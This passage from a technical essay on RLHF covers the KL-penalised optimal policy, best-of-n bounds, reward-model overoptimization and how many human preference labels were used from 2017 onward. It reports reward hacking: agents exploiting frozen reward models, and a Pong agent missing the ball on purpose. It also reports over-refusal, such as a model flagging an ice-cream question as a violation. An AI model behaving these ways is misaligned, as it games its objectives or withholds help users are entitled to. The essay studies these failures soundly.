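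J = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The quantity in square brackets isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into one. If π\* is the result, the objective becomes

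J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy affects only the last term. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

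Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt: dull, good and excellent. The table shows the best policy for two values of β.

| | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull response | 0 | 0.900 | 0.757 | 0.005 |
| Good response | 1 | 0.099 | 0.226 | 0.032 |
| Excellent response | 3 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.963 |
| Average reward | | 0.10 | 0.28 | 2.92 |
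| KL from the reference model | | 0 | 0.10 nats | 6.55 nats |

The reference model is 900 times as likely to give the dull response as the excellent one. With β at 1, the excellent response's extra three points of reward multiply its odds by e³, or about 20, so the dull response is still 45 times as likely. With β at 0.25, the same three points multiply its odds by e¹², or about 163,000, so the excellent response becomes 181 times as likely as the dull one. Depending on β, the same formula can therefore produce a policy that mostly repeats the reference model or one that mostly follows the reward.

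The log-odds of the excellent response over the dull one are the sum of a contribution from the reference model and one from the reward. The reference model contributes −6.8, and the reward contributes 3 or 12, depending on β. This gives a simple way to divide the credit, but the shares change with the developer's choice of β.

The reference model still limits what the reward can do. If it gave the excellent response a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the best policy would almost never produce it, even with β at 0.25. But a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so a large enough reward, or a small enough β, can overcome any starting probability, however low.

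A real model has too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z, so developers approximate the best policy by reinforcement learning or by sampling. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to single tokens. Its exponent contains the value of choosing a token, which depends on the reward the finished response will get. Estimating that value is the hard part of writing, and the reference model doesn't provide that estimate.

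### The reference model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. In Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times how well it fits the evidence. Here π₀ is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence, so RLHF starts with a model of what people write and updates it on information about what they want. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained prior in this way.

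Suppose the rule is that a chatbot must never curse. The update sets the probability of every response containing a curse to zero and rescales the rest, so their relative probabilities stay the same. This fits the view that most of the chatbot's behavior comes from pretraining, since the rule only removes responses from the pretrained model's distribution.

If β shrinks to zero, only the reward remains, and the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every possible response. They cite earlier work on summarization, story generation, dialogue and code in which maximizing a reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

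The objective itself leads to a loss of variety, but a loss of fluency suggests that the reward was wrong or that training went badly, because a perfect reward would not give its top score to a garbled sentence. Losing variety may also matter less to someone who wants one good answer. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this for tasks such as translation, but reply that a full distribution also conveys how uncertain the model is.

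"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the KL term deserves the credit for RLHF's success, because reinforcement learning degenerates without it, while some methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. This is a reason to think of RLHF as matching a target distribution instead of maximizing a score. It isn't a reason to think that the reward contributed little to that target, because the divergence in the argument is the distance to π\*, which is the pretrained model's distribution reweighted by the reward.

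### How far policies move

Best-of-n sampling gives a useful scale for KL distances because its cost has a simple formula. Imagine ranking all the reference model's possible responses by reward, and let u be the share of its probability on responses no better than a given one. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, values near 1 are more likely, and the ratio of the two probability densities is n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this ratio is the KL divergence:

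KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 3.17 nats for n = 64. Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely responses, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in n samples, as is usual for long answers.

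Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n samples has a higher reward than a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the fresh sample has it one time in n + 1.

| Samples | KL, at most | Win rate against one sample, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 nats | 75% |
| 6 | 0.96 nats | 86% |
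| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 99.9% |

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model of text, the per-token divergence between this method's policy and the KL-penalized optimum shrinks to zero as responses get longer, provided n and β are suitably matched.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling does. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, report that the KL divergence from the initial policy was typically under 100 nats, for responses of up to 128 tokens. Their final policies did about as well as best-of-64 sampling or better, although they call this comparison very rough. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, a policy trained with PPO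 was further from the SFT model than a best-of-n policy with the same average reward. Another of their policies was 250 nats from the SFT model, and it had optimized the reward model so hard that its summaries became bad.

Whether these distances are large depends on how much information a response contains. If a model typically chooses among about three equally plausible tokens, each token carries log 3, or 1.1 nats, so a 128-token reply carries about 140 nats and a 48-token summary about 53. On this rough assumption, the best-of-64 distance is about 2% of the information in the reply, and a shift of 100 nats is about 70%. A shift of 250 nats is nearly five times the information in the summary, so the policy at that distance was writing text that the SFT model would practically never write.

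Best-of-n sampling stays within a small KL distance of the starting model, but not every RLHF policy does. The argument for pretraining could still be right if good results require the policy to stay close to that model, which is a claim about the KL penalty.

### What the reference model contains

The reference model is usually the SFT model, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues and for InstructGPT. This weakens the argument for pretraining, because a policy that stays near the SFT model keeps what it learned from demonstrations as well as from pretraining. The argument fits Bai and colleagues' work better, because their initial policy was a context-distilled model, which is a pretrained model trained to behave as if a prompt for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness were always present.

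The reference model can also reflect earlier rewards. Developers often repeat reward modeling and reinforcement learning in several rounds, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that each round uses its own starting model as the reference. Under the formula for the best policy, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so four rounds with the same reward and β = 1 produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.25.

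In the three-response example, those four rounds move the policy by 0.10, 0.42, 0.71 and 0.19 nats. Each move is small, but together they raise the excellent response's probability from 0.1% to 96% and leave the policy 6.55 nats from the original model. A small KL distance in the latest round is therefore poor evidence that rewards have changed the model little overall.

### Training with little or no penalty

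If good results depend on the penalty, weakening it should make them worse, and some experiments found that it did. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of penalty coefficients (β) for InstructGPT. Human ratings were poor with no penalty and with β at 2, and best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, even though they were also mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage of training.

*SuperHF* (2023) found a similar pattern when varying only the KL coefficient in RLHF. The average reward was −2.86 without a penalty, −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. The paper attributes the low scores at small coefficients to unstable training. It also describes a model trained without the penalty using the paper's own alternative to RLHF, which uses supervised learning. When a user asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards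 and that moderators would review it. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every question designed to provoke bad behavior, and to some ordinary ones.

But Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. At that setting, a policy 100 nats from its starting point loses 0.1 points of reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a response scoring 0.1 points higher will be preferred only 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary." Their training still produced useful assistants, though some earlier policies had a milder form of the ice cream problem and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They blamed this on training too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

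With coefficients this small, the closed-form optimum is also a poor guide to where training ends up. With β at 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by e⁵⁰, and with β at 0.001 it multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰⁰. A policy that reached either optimum would put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. The actual policies didn't, so something other than the penalty must have limited how far they moved. The likely reasons are that training stopped long before the optimum and that PPO limits how much the policy can change in each update.

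In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the penalty more systematically. Human judgments of many policies would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

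The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, an effect Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so the researchers left it out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

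If this result holds generally, a developer could replace the penalty by saving the policy at intervals and keeping the best version. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings, and the failures without a penalty in InstructGPT and *SuperHF* suggest that it does. Even without the penalty, PPO restrained Gao and colleagues' policies by discouraging each new policy from moving far from a recent one, which indirectly slows movement away from the original. They couldn't explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

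Even without the KL penalty, the policy still starts from the pretrained model. Brown and colleagues write that without a starting point from an earlier stage, reinforcement learning on language tasks "would be completely infeasible." The need for this starting point is much better evidence for the importance of pretraining than the penalty is, since some policies did well with almost no penalty, but all of them started from a pretrained model.

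### When the policy outruns the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy exploring and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason would apply just as much to a mediocre reference model, because it depends on which responses people compared.

The video game agents of 2017 support this explanation, because they had no pretrained model to stay close to and still exploited the reward model once new comparisons stopped. A KL penalty partly substitutes for collecting more comparisons, because it keeps the policy producing outputs for which the old comparisons are still useful.

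The fitted curves of Gao and colleagues show how the safe distance depends on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants. The score rises at first, peaks when log d reaches a/b − 1, and then falls. As the proxy reward models got larger, b got smaller while a hardly changed, so policies could travel further before the score peaked. A larger policy, by contrast, peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one, although it started out better and gained less. The safe distance therefore depended mostly on the quality of the reward model, not on the size of the pretrained policy.

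They also predicted, but did not test, that the final gold score would rise by b·d·log k if developers covered the same distance in k rounds and trained a new reward model on fresh labels before each. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances in d add up across rounds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward, so dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem of optimizing too far for learned preferences.

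Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to keep the reward model accurate without collecting new labels. After a period of training, they retrained the reward model on the original comparisons but gave more weight to pairs the current policy was relatively likely to write. They then made the current policy the new reference model and continued training. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored each policy's summary above the dataset's reference summary on the Reddit summarization task.

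| Starting model | Standard RLHF | With corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three or four points. Ackermann and colleagues also varied β in standard PPO to check whether their method worked only by loosening the KL restraint. Tuning β helped, but no value they tried matched the new method's best score or its trade-off between reward and KL.

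Correcting the reward model improved the trade-off, which suggests that the KL penalty partly compensates for errors in the reward model. If staying close to the pretrained model mattered only because that model is valuable, the correction shouldn't have changed the trade-off.

Much of the gain, however, came from updating the reference model. In a separate single-run test, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. PPO with the original reward model and an updated reference model won 67.5%, so this update alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The reweighting was very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to stop them from becoming extreme, so even a pair that the current policy was e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to write counted at most about 10% more. Such a small correction may not have made the reward model much more accurate.

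The test is therefore modest evidence for their explanation. It is more direct evidence against the idea that a policy should stay near its original model, since the policies improved when the researchers stopped keeping them close to it.

### How much a few nats can change

The reward can add a lot even when a policy stays close to its reference model. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers. Removing those answers and leaving the rest in proportion produces a KL divergence of only log(1/0.98), or about 0.02 nats, but for many uses it would make an unacceptable product acceptable. A policy could also move many nats from its reference model by switching to unusual synonyms, which would benefit no one. Gao and colleagues make the same point about changes unrelated to the reward and small, well-targeted changes.

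A win rate like InstructGPT's 73.4% over its SFT model would also require only a small KL divergence. If someone with the labelers' exact preferences picked the best of three SFT answers each time, that answer would beat a fresh one about 75% of the time, and the KL divergence from the SFT model would be at most 0.43 nats. This supports part of the pretraining view, because it means that the SFT model could often have written an answer as good as InstructGPT's. But picking the best answer requires knowing the labelers' preferences, and KL divergence doesn't measure what it took to learn them.

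The gains from well-directed selection can also be large. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Under the closed-form optimum, the average reward then rises by σ²/β at a cost of σ²/(2β²) nats, so that

gain in average reward = σ√(2 × KL)

At 3.17 nats, the gain is 2.5 standard deviations, which makes the average response better than about 99% of what the reference model writes. At 100 nats, the gain would be 14 standard deviations, though real rewards won't follow a bell curve that far out. Still, if policies tens of nats from the reference model perform roughly like best-of-64, most of their movement away from it probably did little to improve the reward.

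Bai and colleagues observed a relationship of this form during training, with the reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They suggested using it to tell whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on some of its existing behaviors, a question they called subtle and "perhaps ill-defined." Under their proposal, training counts as focusing for as long as this relationship holds. But the relationship can't settle the question. Reweighting existing responses can produce it, as the calculation above shows, but so can almost any small change to the policy. Bai and colleagues explain that this is because the reward grows in proportion to the change while the KL divergence grows with its square. The early stages of learning a new skill could therefore produce the same relationship.

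## What human label counts from 2017 onward show

In 2017, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million, even though its model had already learned from an enormous amount of text. This increase of more than a thousandfold is evidence against the view that pretraining replaced most of the feedback models used to need, but it is weak evidence because the tasks changed too. The early experiments still help separate what the labels contributed from where the skill came from.

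### Training from random weights

Christiano and colleagues tested reward modeling on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The policies and reward models started from random weights. They withheld each task's true reward from the agent. They also blacked out the Atari score and kept episodes from visibly ending when a robot fell over or a player died, because these cues would have revealed part of the goal.

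Contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which "better things happen." They could also rate the clips equal or say they couldn't tell. They took three to five seconds to answer on average. The reward model averaged the predictions of three networks, and the contractors mostly saw pairs on which those networks disagreed. Labeling continued throughout training, so people could judge new behavior as the agent learned it.

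On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with 1,400 labels from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward also favored behavior that usually leads to success. On the Ant robot task, human labels clearly beat simulated ones, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

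The Atari games were harder, and the researchers used 5,500 human labels for each. Agents trained on simulated labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. They caught up more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never did on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, but on Qbert the agent trained on them failed to get past the first level. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. An agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom scores, but the labelers rewarded any progress toward passing one. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

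The researchers also taught behaviors that had no existing reward function. Besides the backflip, they used 800 labels to make a robot run on one leg and about 1,300 to make the Enduro agent stay level with other cars. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one the robot learned from less than an hour of feedback.

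In these experiments, the labels specified the goal, and the agents learned how to reach it by trial and error. The backflip agent had about 70 hours of simulated experience. The Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play, and the 5,500 labeled pairs of clips cover at most 0.55% of that play.

The 2017 agents had even less feedback than language models get in RLHF, and no pretraining, yet the feedback determined what they learned to do. This weakens the argument that feedback can't have contributed much to RLHF because there was so little of it. But a language model in ordinary RLHF has no game or physics simulator to practice in, so it has to get most of its skill elsewhere, and pretraining is the obvious source.

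### What happens when labeling stops

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the results were poor. An untrained agent shows people only a small range of behavior, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that agents could exploit even a good reward model. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. On three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models kept receiving labels. The new agents' predicted reward rose while their actual score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward model.

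In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels at any time, to give enough weight to the agent's current behavior. A total label count therefore includes labels that had become less useful by the end of training.

### Starting from demonstrations

In their main experiment, Ibarz and colleagues gave agents a better starting point by training them to imitate an expert game tester, who had recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agents then trained with up to 6,800 preference labels, most of which came from a simulated judge.

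Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on labels alone made no progress. Both games require long sequences of correct moves, so an agent without demonstrations almost never does anything a labeler would have reason to prefer.

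Adding about 1,000 comparison labels to the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation alone on seven of the nine games. On Pong and Enduro, the agents outplayed the human expert, as proponents of reward modeling had predicted.

Pretraining on text probably helps a language model much as demonstrations helped these agents, by making its early attempts good enough for comparisons to be useful. But the pretraining has to be relevant to the task. When Ibarz and colleagues gave their reward model image features from a network trained on small photographs, it needed only slightly fewer labels, and only on a few games.

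More labels wouldn't have fixed every problem either. In the runs with human labels, people made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm on most games. Their deliberate choices sometimes did more harm. In Pong they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

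### The first tests on a pretrained language model

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, in a positive, happy style for one task and a vividly descriptive style for the other. Labelers picked the best of four continuations.

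People preferred text from policies trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's text 88% of the time for the happy style and 86% for the descriptive one. They also preferred the happy policy to one trained on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time. Using more labels hardly helped. Against policies trained on 20,000 labels, the 5,000-label policies won 48% and 47% of the time, and policies trained on 10,000 labels performed similarly.

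Five thousand labels were enough to train a model whose output people liked, but they may not have captured everything the labelers wanted. In a separate experiment with a smaller GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and trained a reward model on its choices. It took 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated labels to train a policy that did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier.

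On the style tasks, collecting all the labels at the start worked as well as collecting them throughout training. The result was very different in Pong, and pretraining is a likely reason. GPT-2 could already write passable continuations, some happier than others, so the first comparisons covered much the same kind of text as the final policy wrote. A KL penalty also kept the policy within about 10 nats of its starting point. Pretraining may therefore reduce the number of labels needed by keeping early ones useful for longer.

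Summarization took far more labels and went less well. With 60,000 labels for each of two datasets, the policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers," copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying did keep the summaries truthful, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only by SFT.

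Labelers preferred the copied Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Two labelers chose the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with 61% for two of the researchers and 25% expected by chance.

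It is unclear whether more labels helped. On Reddit, the 60,000-label policy beat the 15,000-label policy 79% of the time but lost to the 30,000-label policy 60% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise and considered data quality their main limitation.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used a similar number of labels, about 65,000 comparisons, and got very different results. People preferred their model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries, and for better reasons than copying. Stiennon and colleagues had supervised their labelers much more closely, but they also used larger models and began reinforcement learning from an SFT model. The starting point matters because when Ziegler and colleagues started from an SFT model, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news.

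### Counting the labels in later work

Later counts are hard to compare because developers count different things. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would amount to 198,000 pairs if each ranking covered four responses and almost 1.2 million if each covered nine. The number of pairs overstates how much the labelers contributed, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

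Preference datasets can also include AI labels, so their size can overstate the number of human labels. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of a popular public mixture of about 796,000 pairs. Only about 273,000, or 34%, reflect human judgments. These include 115,396 helpfulness comparisons from the data for Anthropic's 2022 assistant and 93,301 pairs based on the reactions of Reddit users, who weren't labeling for an AI developer. GPT-4 labeled about 362,000 of the others.

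The largest collection is mostly AI-labeled too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs and combined human and AI labels. The researchers used the human labels partly to find pairs the reward model got wrong. Language models then labeled new pairs similar to those, using human-labeled pairs as examples. The annotators could also consult search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgment themselves.

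Some recent developers have used far fewer labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two human-annotated datasets.

In the table, a comparison counts as one bit, a choice among four options as two, and a ranking of nine items as 18.5. A kilobyte (kB) is 8,000 bits.

| Work | Labels | Source of labels | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
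| Christiano and colleagues, one robotics task | 700 comparisons (900 for the backflip) | People | 0.1 kB |
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 5,500 comparisons | People | 0.7 kB |
| Ibarz and colleagues, one Atari game | Up to 6,800 comparisons, plus demonstrations | Mostly simulated | 0.9 kB |
| Ziegler and colleagues, one style | 5,000 choices among four | People | 1.3 kB |
| Ziegler and colleagues, one summarization dataset | 60,000 choices among four | People | 15 kB |
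| Stiennon and colleagues | About 65,000 comparisons | People | 8 kB |
| InstructGPT | 33,000 rankings of four to nine | People | At most 77 kB |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant, helpfulness only | About 115,000 comparisons | People | 14 kB |
| Llama 2 | About 1.4 million comparisons | People | 175 kB |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 82,000 pairs | About 50,000 from people | 10 kB |
| Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million pairs | Mostly AI, at most about 1 million from people | 3.3 MB |

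### What the bits measure

If each of Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons carries at most one bit, together they carry at most 175 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Allowing ties raises the limit to 1.58 bits per label, and graded ratings can raise it further. One of the human datasets in *Nemotron-Cascade* uses a seven-point scale, which allows up to 2.8 bits per label.

Errors and disagreement lower the amount of information. If a label is wrong with probability p, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, it carries

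1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, which means they were wrong 5% of the time and each label carried 0.71 bits of information. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair was equally hard, one labeler's choice carries only about 0.16 bits about another's. At that rate, 1.4 million comparisons would hold about 28 kilobytes about people's shared preferences.

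Changing a single bit, the sign of the reward, can turn a model's best behavior into its worst. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write happy text, a bug reversed that sign. It also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

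That bit had such a large effect because GPT-2 could write either kind of text after pretraining, and the labels had trained the reward model to tell them apart.

### Why the counts rose

Label counts probably rose mainly because the tasks became much broader. Each reward model in 2017 covered one task, so the 900 backflip labels were useless for teaching a robot to run on one leg. The comparisons for InstructGPT and Llama 2 had to cover many kinds of request, including stories, advice and factual questions.

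Pretraining also lets each label affect more of a model's behavior. A label can help specify how the model treats requests in general, rather than just a movement, as in 2017. For example, what InstructGPT learned about following instructions carried over to requests in French and questions about Python, because it had already learned both in pretraining.

For a fixed task, pretraining seems to reduce the number of labels needed. At the rates Stiennon and colleagues found, doubling the size of the pretrained network improves a reward model roughly as much as tripling the number of comparisons. The cleanest test, training the same assistant from random and from pretrained weights and counting the labels each needed, would not work because the random network would produce gibberish that people could not meaningfully compare.

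Disagreement over labels and repeated collection also make the totals hard to interpret. When people disagree more, each label carries less information, so developers need more of them. By the estimates above, a 2017 label carried more than four times as much information as an InstructGPT comparison. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for Reddit posts, people preferred a policy trained with fresh labels to one trained only on early labels in roughly two-thirds of comparisons. A developer who collects new labels for each version of a model will end up with a large total, some of it about text that the final model would never write.

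The third factor is money. Going from 65,000 comparisons to 1.4 million takes about 4.4 doublings. At Stiennon and colleagues' rate of 1.1% per doubling, that would add only about 5% to the reward model's accuracy, but a company selling an assistant to millions of people might pay for it. In 2017 the researchers could stop once a robot did a convincing backflip. Even for Atari, they estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so they had little reason to economize further. These totals therefore show how many labels developers chose to use, which may be far more than they needed.

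### How few labels might be enough

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) started from the same base model as Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and tried to match it with 9,000 labeled examples. They say Meta used millions of human annotations to align Llama 3.

1. Fine-tune the base model on 5,000 example responses.
2. Fine-tune another copy as a judge, using 4,000 human ratings of responses on a scale from 0 to 10.
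3. Have the base model invent new prompts, and sample 200 responses to each of 50,000 prompts.
4. Keep the response to each prompt that the judge rates highest, and fine-tune the base model on everything kept so far.
5. Repeat the last two steps for a total of ten rounds.

They then averaged scores over five sets of test prompts, using both GPT-4o and Armo, an open reward model, as evaluators.

| Model | GPT-4o score | Armo score |
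|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples in the prompt | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| After SFT on 5,000 examples | 7.94 | 7.78 |
| After ten rounds with the judge | 8.22 | 8.34 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 |

SFT alone closed 93% of the gap between the base model and Meta's assistant by GPT-4o's scores, and 86% by Armo's. This fits the view that pretraining supplied most of what the assistant needed. Adding the learned judge then closed about nine-tenths of the remaining gap by either measure. The judge's 4,000 ratings contain at most 1.7 kilobytes of information.

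The judge itself relied heavily on pretraining. On a benchmark of choosing the better of two answers, the base model did no better than guessing when its prompt contained only three examples. Fine-tuning on the ratings raised its accuracy from 49% to 67%. Accuracy rose to 85% when the model's single whole-number score was replaced by an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each. Pretraining had evidently given the model a lot of information about what makes an answer good, but using that information took some human ratings and a better way of reading out the model's judgments.

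Nine thousand still understates the number of labels behind *ALMA*'s results, because Yasunaga and colleagues used Armo's scores to choose between versions of their method and so benefited indirectly from the data that had trained Armo. They also replaced labels with computation, using 512 high-end GPUs for about five days. They focused on helpfulness and accuracy and left safety largely to future work, which matters because a small sample contains few examples of rare failures. A few thousand labels may be enough to make answers good on average but too few to make them reliable, since a fault that occurs in one response in a thousand would appear only about four times among 4,000 rated responses.

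Another way to use fewer labels is to choose more useful comparisons. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues treat the choice of which pairs to show and which annotators to ask as a problem of experimental design. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier bounds mostly covered the worst case. But such theory is difficult to apply to a large neural network, and it does not yet give the number of labels needed for a general assistant.

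In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each pair would win. They requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most.

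One prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have taught the reward model almost nothing, so the method selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead. Christiano and colleagues also chose pairs by disagreement in 2017, but doing so made results worse on some tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random. The approach may work better now because all 100 networks can use features that a pretrained model has already learned.

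The labels in this experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final results. That model was trained on real human feedback, but its labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one the new reward model assumed. Real people's choices fit the formula less closely, so the tenfold reduction in labels might shrink with human labelers. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method could match a billion with ordinary RLHF. This is much more speculative, because it extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested.

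They also tried training the policy directly on the choices as each one arrived, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than ordinary RLHF but much worse than their online method that used a reward model. One of the original reasons for using a reward model was to get more out of a limited number of human judgments. This result supports that reason and suggests that the advantage remains even when the policy starts from a pretrained model.

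## Whether values come from preference labels or from pretraining

Saying that an assistant's values come from its reward model is ambiguous, because a reward model starts out as a pretrained language model and then gets a small amount of training on human comparisons. Those few comparisons can be enough for it to score many new answers. But when it prefers one answer to another, the preference could come from the comparisons or from the pretraining text.

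Researchers who study a model's values mostly use the term to mean the positions it favors on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants.

### Changing only the starting network

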